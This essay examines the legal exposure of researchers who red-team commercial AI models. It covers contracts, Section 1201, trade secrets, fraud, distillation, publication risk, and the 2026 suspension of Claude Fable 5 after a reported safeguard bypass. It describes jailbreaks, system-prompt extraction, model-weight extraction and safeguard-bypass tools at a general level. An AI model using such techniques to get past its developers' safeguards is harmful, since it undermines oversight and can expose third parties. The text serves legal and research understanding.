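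Under OpenAI's services agreement, neither side is normally liable for indirect losses such as lost profits, but that protection doesn't cover a customer who breaches the restrictions on reverse engineering, safeguards and competing models. The agreement also caps each side's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If the university group spent $2,000 recovering a model's last layer and had bought nothing else, it would owe at most $2,000. But the cap doesn't apply to wilful misconduct, and OpenAI could argue that the extraction was deliberate.

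The cap also doesn't apply to the customer's duty to indemnify OpenAI, which is a duty to cover its costs when a third party sues over a use that broke the agreement. If researchers exposed patients' records through a membership-inference attack and the patients sued OpenAI, the researchers' university might have to pay for the company's defence. When an attack reveals personal data, this duty could cost the customer far more than OpenAI's own claim.

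A company may care more about stopping the work than about recovering money. OpenAI's consumer terms require arbitration for most disputes, but either side can ask a court for an injunction to stop unauthorized use of the service or misappropriation of intellectual property. The company can therefore go to court without waiting for an arbitrator to decide whether it lost anything.

Researchers have a few defences besides the lack of harm. Xiao and colleagues report that some have disputed that the terms bind them, or argued that federal copyright law overrides a contract claim that amounts to control over copying. OpenAI's ban on reverse engineering also doesn't apply where the law prohibits such a ban. In the European Union, the Software Directive lets anyone with the right to use a copy of a program observe, study and test how it works, even if the contract forbids it. The directive may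 not help a customer who queries a model on OpenAI's servers, because that customer doesn't have a copy.

American lawyers may not help a client commit a crime or fraud. But breaking a contract is not usually a crime, and Xiao and colleagues explain that a lawyer may advise a client that a breach is worth the consequences. A university could reasonably decide that a small extraction study is worth the consequences of a breach if the data doesn't expose third parties and nobody lied to get the account.

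### Section 1201 and technical locks

Congress passed Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act in 1998 to give legal backing to the encryption and passwords that protect copyrighted works. A plaintiff suing under it must prove that it has a protected work, that a technological measure "effectively controls access" to the work, and that the defendant circumvented the measure. Some courts, though not the Ninth Circuit, also require a connection between the circumvention and copyright infringement.

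A measure, such as a password, clearly controls access if it ordinarily requires a person to apply some information or process, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. Circumventing a measure means decrypting, avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing it without the owner's authority. Using a valid password without permission generally isn't circumvention, according to a Massachusetts federal court that Pathway Medical quoted, because the measure has worked as intended.

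The publisher Ziff Davis accused OpenAI of ignoring robots.txt, a file that asks automated visitors to keep out of parts of a website. In December 2025, the court in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Stein, 2025) dismissed the publisher's circumvention claim, comparing the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. Researchers who test OpenAI's models could use the same argument, that a request to keep out is not a technical barrier.

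A developer's hidden instructions may include a sentence telling the model not to reveal them, and a researcher may get the model to reveal them anyway. The sentence is a request in ordinary language, like robots.txt, but it is more of a barrier than a file that a crawler can ignore, because the model usually follows it. A separate filter that blocks any answer containing the hidden instructions looks more like a lock. Even then, a researcher who gets the text past the filter has only typed a question into the interface the company provided for that purpose.

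Courts have sometimes treated modest technical obstacles as protections that Section 1201 forbids circumventing. Xiao and colleagues note that in 2022 a federal court in Connecticut held that getting around YouTube's measures against downloading videos was probably a violation. They place attacks on machine-learning systems among the research with the greatest Section 1201 risk, along with penetration testing and some kinds of auditing and scraping. Studies that use a platform as its designers intended carry much less risk.

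The plaintiff must also show that the access control protects a copyrighted work, which depends on the type of attack. A system prompt may be long and original enough to qualify, and training-data extraction can produce whole passages of someone's book. It is uncertain whether copyright protects model weights, which are numbers produced by a training process. Evasion attacks don't give the researcher access to any work.

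Under Section 1201, a court can order a defendant to stop and can award either actual losses or statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If the court counted each of 10,000 queries as a separate act, the minimum statutory damages would be $2 million. Criminal liability requires a wilful violation for commercial advantage or private financial gain, and the criminal provisions don't apply to nonprofit educational institutions, so a professor who publishes the results and sells nothing is unlikely to be prosecuted under the section.

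### The 2024 petition for an AI research exemption

Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the Copyright Office, can exempt particular activities from Section 1201. One exemption already covers good-faith security research. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for another that would let people circumvent locks on generative AI models to study bias. The Hacking Policy Council, which advocates legal protection for security research, and some academics supported a wider exemption for "trustworthiness" research, which would also cover tests for inaccuracy, toxic output, sexual images of real people and copyright infringement.

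The Department of Justice and members of Congress also wrote to the Copyright Office to support protecting AI research, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. The Librarian agreed that the research was valuable but refused the exemption, mainly because the Office concluded that Section 1201 didn't prohibit most of what the researchers wanted to do. In the Office's view, using jailbreak prompts, getting around rate limits and opening another account after a ban are not circumvention in themselves.

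According to Pathway Medical's summary, the Office reasoned that an adversarial prompt is technologically indistinguishable from an ordinary one. The user types text, and the system processes it in the normal way. The Office also thought that many of the problems researchers described, such as losing their accounts, came from the companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption from copyright law wouldn't change.

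The refusal to grant an exemption helps researchers who attack models by sending queries. If a company threatens the university group under Section 1201, the group can cite the Office's view that such methods don't fall under the statute. But a court could disagree, whereas an exemption would have given the group a legal defence.

The refusal also leaves a gap in legal protection for researchers who do bypass technical locks. Some phone apps contain an encrypted model that runs on the phone. A researcher who decrypts such a model to look for security flaws can rely on the security exemption if they meet its conditions. One who decrypts it to test whether it works worse on darker skin probably can't, because that isn't a security flaw. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that non-security research of this kind still risks liability.

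The 2024 exemptions last until October 2027. The Copyright Office invited petitions for that round in June 2023, about sixteen months before the final rule. On the same timetable, petitions for new exemptions would have been due in the summer of 2026, and researchers who missed that date would have to wait for a rule in 2030.

### Trade secrets

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. The owner must also prove misappropriation, which includes acquiring the secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that it was obtained by improper means. The secret must relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, which includes any large AI service.

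A commercial model's hidden width, last layer, system prompt or unpublished training set could meet the definition of a trade secret. A chatbot's willingness to insult people is a poor candidate, because any customer can discover it by talking to the chatbot. Trade-secret claims therefore fit extraction attacks much better than evasion attacks or most jailbreaks.

It is harder for the company to show that the group used improper means. The statute expressly excludes reverse engineering from improper means, and the university group works out the matrix *W* by analysing answers that it bought. Improper means do include misrepresentation and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy. The company might argue that the group breached its contract, but a promise not to reverse-engineer a product isn't a promise to keep a secret. The company would have a stronger claim if the group lied about who it was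 to get access.

The scale of the querying could also count against the group. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), the defendants used a bot to collect millions of life-insurance quotes from a public website. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, reasoned that the collection could be a trade secret even though each quote was public, and that using a bot might be an improper way to acquire it, because the bot gathered more quotes than any person could. An extraction attack also combines many answers that each reveal almost nothing. But the insurance defendants had taken much of a competitor's database, while the group calculates something that no answer contains. Courts would have to decide whether that difference makes the attack more like reverse engineering.

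A trade-secret owner who wins can get an injunction and damages for its losses and the defendant's unjust gains, or a reasonable royalty in place of those damages. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice that amount. Stealing a trade secret can also be a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended to benefit someone other than the owner economically, which is difficult to show against an academic who wants to publish a paper about a leak.

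### *OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical*

A lawsuit filed in Massachusetts in February 2025 could have clarified whether getting a chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions is theft. OpenEvidence and Pathway both sold AI tools that answered doctors' medical questions. OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway co-founder Louis Mullie had tried to get its chatbot to reveal the system prompt by mixing requests for it with ordinary questions about drugs, and called these attempts "cyberattacks". Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) reported that OpenEvidence also accused Pathway of stealing medical credentials to gain access.

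OpenEvidence sued Pathway over trade secrets, breach of contract, computer fraud, circumvention under Section 1201 and unfair competition. It asked for access to Pathway's source code and internal communications, and for the destruction of Pathway's products. Demands like these would be very disruptive for a university lab, even if it expected to win.

In June 2025 Pathway Medical asked the court to dismiss OpenEvidence's lawsuit. It described the alleged attack as one fifteen-minute chat in which the chatbot mostly replied that the questions were outside its scope. It argued that OpenEvidence had never specified what was secret about its prompt, and had instead used phrases such as "crown jewel". It also noted that some companies, including Anthropic, publish their system prompts. That weakens any claim that every system prompt is valuable because nobody knows it, though OpenEvidence's own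 prompt could still have been secret.

Pathway's best argument was that the attempt had failed. The civil statute covers people who acquire, disclose or use a secret, and doesn't mention attempts. This argument would protect a researcher whose attack on a chatbot fails, but one who succeeds, and so has a result worth reporting, would need other legal defences. Pathway argued similarly under Section 1201 that a person who hasn't got past a lock hasn't circumvented it.

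OpenEvidence also alleged that Mullie had entered an invalid National Provider Identifier, the number that the US government assigns to health-care providers. The company gave health professionals unlimited free use and normally asked American ones for this number. Pathway replied that Mullie was a licensed doctor in Canada, where doctors don't have such numbers, and that he had used his real name and email address. It added that OpenEvidence's staff had done much the same to look at Pathway's product. Inventing a credential is a bad idea for a researcher even if access is free, because it gives the company evidence of misrepresentation, which is one of the listed improper means.

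OpenEvidence filed an amended complaint in August 2025, according to JD Supra. The same month, Doximity, a professional network for doctors that OpenEvidence was also suing, announced that it had bought Pathway. OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway case in October but kept the right to sue again, and planned to pursue the allegations against Doximity instead (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). It then settled a third case, against Veracity Health (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025).

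The Doximity case lasted another year. Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, reported on October 20 that the two companies had settled. By then they had sued each other, and the dispute included accusations that people had impersonated doctors. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) lists questions the Pathway case left open, including whether a person can "readily" ascertain a system prompt by proper means if a chatbot will disclose it when asked the right question.

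The case is a poor guide to what would happen to an academic, because Mullie worked for a competitor and OpenEvidence said it feared losing its market advantage. A university group that reports a leak to the developer and doesn't build a product has a much stronger defense against the charge of improper conduct, though it would still have to pay lawyers to make it.

### Fraud

Research planned to comply with the CFAA can still raise problems under fraud statutes. Xiao and colleagues discovered this while planning a study of commercial age-verification services, which estimate a person's age or check it against an identity card. They wanted participants to wear simple disguises and present various cards to test how easily the services could be fooled. They took care to avoid unauthorized access to any system and to protect participants' data, but the experiment still required people to give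 the services false information.

Wire fraud is the broadest federal offence. A prosecutor must show a material deception, an intent to defraud, the use of interstate communications and a scheme that would have deprived someone of money or property if it had worked. Almost any internet traffic counts as interstate communication. The maximum sentence is normally twenty years. The Justice Department's policy on good-faith security research concerns charges under the CFAA, so it doesn't protect anyone from a wire-fraud charge.

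Researchers rarely take money, but confidential business information can also be property. The Supreme Court held this in *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), a case about a journalist who leaked forthcoming news stories to investors. Xiao and colleagues therefore warn researchers not to assume that making no profit protects them. A group that uses a false name to extract a model's hidden parameters may be obtaining property through deception. It is harder to say what property a group obtains when it uses a false name to count how often a chatbot refuses a request.

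Courts have limited what counts as fraud. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court held that depriving someone of economically useful information that they need to make a decision is not in itself wire fraud. A researcher's silence about an experiment is therefore not wire fraud merely because the company would have liked to know about it. In *Desnick v. ABC*, a civil case about undercover reporters, a federal appeals court found no fraudulent scheme where the aim was to expose bad practices to the public. An audit that sends invented job applications to a hiring model to test for discrimination has a similar aim.

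In 2025, the Supreme Court weakened a common defence to federal fraud charges. Stamatios Kousisis had won contracts for painting work in Philadelphia by falsely promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business. The state was satisfied with the painting and lost no money. The Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) explains that the Court upheld the convictions because the statute doesn't require an economic loss. A researcher who lies to get an account can therefore no longer rely on the defence that they paid full price for every query.

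The prosecution would still have to show that the lie was material. The Court mentioned two tests and chose neither. Under the first, a lie is material if a reasonable person would consider it important, or if the liar knew or should have known that the recipient probably would. Under the second, the lie must go to the essence of the bargain. Suppose the university group opens an account under a false company name. OpenAI might well consider the planned extraction attack important, which would satisfy the first test. The false name might not satisfy the second, because the bargain is essentially the sale of queries for money.

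Even if the group uses real names, it could still face a wire-fraud charge, because the statute also covers false promises. When the group accepts the terms, it promises not to reverse-engineer the service. If it already intends to break that promise, a prosecutor could argue that it lied. This would turn many planned breaches of contract into potential federal crimes, which is a good reason for courts to resist the argument. Justice Neil Gorsuch raised a similar worry in *Kousisis*, with the example of a babysitter who becomes a federal criminal because she lied about her past to get the job, even though she looks after the children well.

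A person who tells a chatbot a false story to get past its safeguards hasn't necessarily deceived a human, but prosecutors have treated tricks played on computers as fraud before. They charged Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist who downloaded many articles from the academic library JSTOR, with wire fraud partly because he had changed the network addresses that identified his computer. The case never reached trial. In most jailbreak cases, a defendant would probably have a better defence in arguing that they obtained no property than that they deceived no human, since jailbreaks seldom reveal secrets.

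The age-verification study faced an additional legal risk because separate federal statutes punish making and using false identity documents. A good test of a verification service needs a convincing fake, but making a more convincing fake carries more legal risk. Xiao and colleagues suggest copying film-prop makers, who produce documents that work only on camera, such as a card with a blank back or an obviously invented name. This reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because courts disagree about whether a bad forgery is still a forgery. Xiao and colleagues also fear that states requiring websites to check ages might prosecute people who show that the checks don't work.

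Their other suggestions are easier to apply to a commercial model. Researchers should lie only when the experiment needs it, pay the normal price and avoid collecting anything valuable that they don't need. The university group could meet the first two conditions by opening an account in its own name. It can't meet the third if it sets out to recover a confidential matrix, though it could choose to recover only the model's width.

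A company can sue for fraud under state law, but not under the wire-fraud statute itself. It would usually have to show that it relied on the lie and suffered harm. It can also use wire fraud as part of a claim under the federal racketeering statute, which allows triple damages, if it can show a pattern of such crimes and an injury to its business or property.

### Microsoft's suit over resold access

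Microsoft used the racketeering statute in December 2024, when it sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. It alleged that they had stolen API keys, the secret codes that identify paying customers, and used them to sell access to its Azure OpenAI service. It also alleged that they supplied software that helped buyers get past the safeguards and generate harmful images. In February 2025 Microsoft named four of the software's alleged developers, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

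Microsoft sued under the CFAA, Section 1201, trademark law and the racketeering statute, and for trespass and interference with its contracts. It also alleged wire fraud and fraud with "access devices", a legal term that covers account codes as well as payment cards. Most of these claims depended on the stolen keys. The university group pays for its own account, so it could not have defrauded the owner of a stolen key or interfered with that owner's contract with Microsoft.

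A researcher who experiments with a working API key found in somebody's public code is in a position much closer to that of the defendants. The researcher may have no criminal purpose, but is using someone else's credentials to get a service that person pays for. Borrowing a key from a willing colleague isn't theft, but OpenAI's services agreement forbids customers from transferring keys.

A researcher who shares software for getting past a safeguard might face a Section 1201 claim without having stolen anything, because the statute also prohibits supplying tools that are mainly for circumvention. The Copyright Office's view that jailbreak prompts don't circumvent a lock would be a good defence if the software only writes prompts, but it would help less if the software got around a login or used someone else's key.

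A researcher who used only their own account could still be liable for trespass, which is interference with another person's property, in this case a server. Under California law, the owner must show that the interference harmed the computer or impaired its operation, and many other courts require something similar. As with the damage provision of the CFAA, the main risk comes from sending so many queries that the service slows down.

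### The campaign against distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but American developers object when competitors train on their models' outputs. According to Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, OpenAI told a congressional committee in February 2026 that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had got around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect outputs for training. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

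In April the White House's science office treated the accusations as a matter of national security. In a September advisory, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). But an accusation or advisory can't create an offence or exempt researchers from one. In November Reuters described distillation as common and not illegal in itself (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026).

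The legality of an extraction study therefore still depends on contract, copyright, trade-secret and fraud law. If Congress or a federal agency prohibits unauthorized distillation, the effect on researchers will depend largely on how the ban defines it. A ban on using fraudulent accounts to build a competing product would not cover the university group. A ban on collecting outputs to reproduce a model's capabilities would cover the academics who imitated OpenAI's and Cohere's search models, unless it exempted research. Even that ban might not cover the university group, because the last layer alone can't do what the model does.

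Developers can sue a commercial distiller under existing law. They could argue that systematic querying is an improper way to acquire a trade secret, or that opening accounts under false names is fraud. A court that accepted either argument could make extraction research riskier, since neither trade-secret law nor the wire-fraud statute has a general exemption for research. A court could easily distinguish the university group by pointing to the 24,000 fraudulent accounts, provided that the group had used its own name.

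## Legal exposure from publishing an attack

A researcher can be liable for running an attack, for publishing it, or for both. A student who poisons a live model and tells nobody may have committed a damage offence under the CFAA. Eric Corley, by contrast, published a tool that other people had written. In 1999 his magazine, *2600*, posted DeCSS, a program that unlocks encrypted DVDs, on its website. Film studios sued him under Section 1201 for supplying a circumvention tool, and in 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order against him.

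Publishing can also make a legal claim over the attack easier to prove. A methods section usually records which accounts the authors used, how many queries they sent and when. A company may also read it and learn of a breach it hadn't noticed.

In the United States, the usual defence to a claim over publishing an attack is the First Amendment, which protects speech against laws and court orders. It helps much less against a claim over carrying out the attack, because researchers have no general right to break a contract or access a computer without permission to gather material for a paper.

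### Circumvention tools

Section 1201 bans supplying tools that are designed mainly for circumvention, have little other commercial use, or are marketed for circumvention. The exemptions granted every three years don't lift this ban, so a researcher who lawfully decrypts the model in a phone app may still break the law by sharing the decryption program.

The judges in Corley agreed that computer code is speech. They upheld the order because the government may regulate what code does when someone runs it, as long as the rule isn't aimed at the ideas the code expresses. Computer science professor Matthew Green and an inventor later argued that Section 1201 stifled the fair use of copyrighted works, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Matthew Green v. DOJ* (2024). The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. rejected their bid to strike down the statute altogether. Earlier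 in the case, the government had conceded that an academic book Green planned to publish would not violate the ban on tools, even though it would include code for bypassing security measures. A researcher whose paper includes short code examples could make much the same argument.

Courts disagree about when the First Amendment covers code. In February 2026, the Third Circuit accepted that code can be protected speech but held that a distributor of files for 3D-printing guns hadn't shown its code was expressive enough (Krause, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, 2026; Bloomberg Law, *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation*, 2026). In August, Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asked the Supreme Court to adopt the Sixth Circuit's approach, under which the First Amendment covers any code that communicates something and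 judges consider what the code does only when they decide whether the government may restrict it.

This disagreement could matter for jailbreaks. A paper that explains in English why a safeguard fails is clearly speech. A jailbreak prompt may also be in English, but it works somewhat like code because a reader can paste it into a chatbot and get a result. Some attack strings are gibberish found by automated search, and a court that requires expressiveness before granting protection might not protect them. A researcher sued over a prompt would probably do better to argue first that typing it into a chatbot isn't circumvention, which is the Copyright Office's view.

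### Trade secrets

Trade-secret law covers disclosure as well as acquisition. People can be liable for publishing a secret if they know it came from someone who used improper means or who had a duty to keep it. The university group would argue that it worked out the last layer by lawful reverse engineering and is therefore free to publish the result. A blogger who posts a system prompt leaked by an employee has a weaker defence, even if the blogger has never queried the model.

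Publication can destroy a trade secret, so a company has good reason to go to court before a paper appears. American courts have disagreed about whether they may block publication. In *Ford v. Lane* (1999), a federal judge in Michigan refused to stop a website owner from publishing Ford's internal documents, because protecting commercial interests did not justify an order against speech. But in 2003, in a case against Andrew Bunner, who had also posted DeCSS, the California Supreme Court held that free speech did not bar an injunction against disclosing a genuine trade secret. One reason was that the technical details were not a matter of public concern. A lower court then lifted the injunction because the program had already spread across the internet.

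California's approach matters because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered there. A researcher could easily argue that a chatbot's tendency to leak medical records is a matter of public concern, but it would be harder to argue this about the exact width of a model.

### Contracts that forbid publication

Some software contracts prohibit customers from publishing test results. Database researchers call these terms DeWitt clauses, after the computer scientist David DeWitt. His benchmarks in the early 1980s made Oracle's database look slow, and Oracle responded by forbidding its customers to publish benchmarks.

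The First Amendment is a poor defence for a researcher who publishes an attack after agreeing to keep it confidential. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), newspapers named a source after promising him anonymity. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment didn't prevent him from suing over the broken promise.

Consumer law offers better protection. In 2003 a New York court stopped the antivirus company Network Associates from telling customers that they could not publish reviews without its consent. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in standard contracts that prevent individual customers from publishing reviews, including a "performance assessment" of the product. The Act doesn't protect the disclosure of trade secrets, and it doesn't apply to employment contracts or to terms that the customer could negotiate. Because it protects individuals, a researcher who opens a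 personal account is in a better position than a university that buys access for a whole laboratory.

### Disparagement

A company that sues for product disparagement in the United States must generally prove that a statement about its product was false and cost it money. It usually must also show that the author knew the statement was false or was reckless about the truth. The loudspeaker maker Bose sued the publisher of *Consumer Reports* over an inaccurate description of how its speakers sounded, but lost in the Supreme Court in 1984 because the magazine had made an honest mistake.

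Free speech law protects careful authors well. They take more risk when they claim more in the abstract than the experiment showed. "This model leaks patients' records" is harder to defend than "In March, 4 of 200 prompts produced text matching a patient's record."

Companies have also tried to recover losses from bad publicity without proving that the publicity was false. Food Lion, a supermarket chain, sued the broadcaster ABC over undercover reporters who had lied on their job applications. In 1999 a federal appeals court refused to award damages for the broadcast unless Food Lion met the standards for defamation, and allowed it only $2 for the reporters' trespass and disloyalty. An AI company could expect the same objection if it sued over a breach of its terms and sought damages for sales lost after an accurate paper.

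### Orders before publication and three earlier cases

American courts are especially reluctant to forbid speech before it occurs, but they sometimes do. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case months later, after others had published similar information. A developer might cite this case against a paper that gives a working method for extracting weapons instructions from a model, but the developer would have to show that the paper posed a comparable danger.

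A legal threat can be enough to stop researchers from presenting a paper. In 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative, an industry group, invited the public to try to defeat its technology for marking music files. Edward Felten of Princeton and his colleagues gave up any claim to the prize to avoid signing a confidentiality agreement. In April 2001, shortly before they were to present their results, they received a letter warning that publication could expose them to legal action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. They withdrew the paper and later asked a federal court to declare that they could publish it. The recording industry said it had never intended to sue, and the team presented the paper in August. The judge dismissed their case in November without deciding whether the threat had any legal basis.

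In *MBTA v. Anderson* (2008), Boston's transit authority sued three MIT students two days before they were due to present flaws in its fare cards at a conference. A judge temporarily barred them from disclosing information that would help anyone attack the fare system, and they missed the conference. The organizers had already handed out the slides, and the authority had put the students' confidential report in the public court file. Ten days after the first order, another judge refused to extend it. He thought the CFAA's ban on transmitting harmful code to a computer probably did not cover a talk to an audience.

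In June 2013, Volkswagen persuaded the High Court in England to block publication of a secret algorithm until trial. The algorithm was used in a chip that prevents thieves from starting a car without its key. Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham and two Dutch colleagues had worked out the algorithm from software sold online and found weaknesses in the chip. They told the chip's maker about nine months before they planned to publish. The judge thought the software probably had murky origins and that the paper would help car thieves. The researchers refused to publish without the algorithm. The paper appeared in 2015, after both sides agreed to remove one sentence.

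### Free speech outside the United States

The European Convention on Human Rights protects expression but allows restrictions that are necessary to protect confidential information. Judges must weigh the two interests, and the results are hard to predict. In 2008 a Dutch court refused to stop Radboud University from publishing flaws in the Mifare Classic, a chip used in transit cards, including some of Boston's. The court reasoned that any harm would come mainly from the manufacturer having sold a defective chip. Five years later, an English court blocked publication of similar research by some of the same people.

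European Union law exempts people from trade-secret liability if they exercise their right to freedom of expression, or reveal wrongdoing to protect the public interest. The second exemption could more easily protect a researcher who reveals that a company is hiding a dangerous flaw than one who reveals a model's width. A 2024 EU directive also requires member states to let courts quickly dismiss clearly unfounded lawsuits against public participation, but only in cross-border disputes.

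Under English defamation law, a for-profit company must show serious financial loss, and a peer-reviewed statement in a scientific or academic journal is protected unless the author acted with malice. Machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences and on preprint sites. A preprint has not been through peer review, and a court might not treat conference proceedings as a journal.

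In some countries, releasing an attack tool can also be a crime. The UK's Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply a program or data believing that someone is likely to use it for computer crime. That could cover a working attack script even if the researcher never ran it. Germany punishes distributing programs made for certain computer crimes, but its Constitutional Court said in 2009 that the ban doesn't cover dual-use tools merely because criminals could use them. Belgium and China also restrict publishing vulnerabilities.

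### Requests to AI researchers

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, said he found a way in late 2023 to get past the safeguards in OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3. He reported it to both companies. In December he posted a public letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the generator. According to his account, which GeekWire reported in January 2024, Microsoft's legal department demanded through his manager that he delete the post, and he did. OpenAI said that it had investigated and that his technique did not bypass its safety systems. Jones then wrote to members of Congress and Washington State's attorney general, and in March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission about Microsoft's own image generator.

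The First Amendment gave Jones little protection because it restricts the government, not private employers like Microsoft. Whistleblower laws protect some reports to public authorities, but usually not open letters on social media. A university researcher who had no contract with Microsoft could have left the post up and waited to see whether the company sued.

Companies have also asked for smaller changes. Carlini and colleagues measured the width of gpt-3.5-turbo but left the number out of their paper at OpenAI's request. Within days, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta of the University of Southern California published an independent estimate of about 4,096.

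Employers can intervene before a paper is published. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google managers had told staff to "strike a positive tone" in some AI papers, and that researchers had removed all references to Google's products from a paper about recommendation algorithms. That paper did not describe an attack, but the change had the same effect on readers as anonymizing an attack's target. Nobody knows how common such requests are, because researchers who comply often don't mention it.

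### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a report of a safeguard bypass led the US government to restrict two models within days of their release. The testers worked for Amazon, one of the developer's partners, so the case provides little evidence about the risks of uninvited testing. But it shows that testers may have little control over what happens after they report a bypass privately.

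On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared an underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme.

Amazon was a Glasswing partner and one of Anthropic's largest investors. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the bypass Amazon's researchers had found. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the bypass on a call with White House officials arranged for another purpose. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios'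 *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

It is unclear who initiated the test. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often consulted it about security risks and that it didn't discuss the details.

The government and Anthropic gave different accounts of Friday, June 12. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

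At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, as News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported. The restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

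In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it would comply but disagreed with the directive. It said the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all releases of leading models. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided it followed a transparent process set out in statute.

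Officials believed they had stronger evidence. A senior White House official said the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered, citing Politico. Another official told Axios that rival models posed less of a threat because none was as capable as Mythos.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and helped write the international standards on vulnerability disclosure, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she called the order "misguided". She considered the behaviour in the report ordinary defensive work, and thought that trying to remove it would make the model less useful to people protecting software. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report, so other specialists could not check her judgment. CyberScoop reported that dozens of them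 nevertheless signed an open letter asking the government to restore access.

The legal basis of the order was also disputed. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce had regularly sent such letters about semiconductor sales to China but had never sent one this broad. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the *Harvard Law Review*'s blog, argues that it is a stretch to say Anthropic exported the model to users, who receive its answers but never its code or weights. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, sued on June 23 but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the dispute ended without a ruling on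 the government's theory.

The government approved the return of Mythos to a group of American organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable became available again worldwide on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the filter would also block harmless requests more often during routine programming. Anthropic's tests had confirmed that several less capable models could find the same flaws. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre had examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong.

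No court or agency is known to have restricted Amazon's right to discuss its report. The consequences fell mostly on Anthropic and its customers, including researchers who lost access to Fable in the middle of their work. An academic group that sends a report to a developer can't stop the developer, an investor or an official from passing it on, and its own experiment might be among those interrupted.

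Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much capability they add, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. It is developing the scheme with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Under the last criterion, a technique that is already available online scores higher. Publishing a full method could therefore lead the developer and the government to rate the flaw as more severe, even if the model hasn't changed.

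The official response doesn't seem to depend on severity alone. Anthropic said nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that in July, around the time OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol became public, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in the model within hours.

### What authors leave out

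Researchers often reduce their legal risk by withholding the exact prompts, the code or the stolen information. This makes it harder for a company to argue that the paper supplies a tool or discloses a secret, and it may also prevent harm. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* recommends that AI researchers adopt the disclosure norms of cybersecurity, and warns that criminals and terrorists already use jailbreaks.

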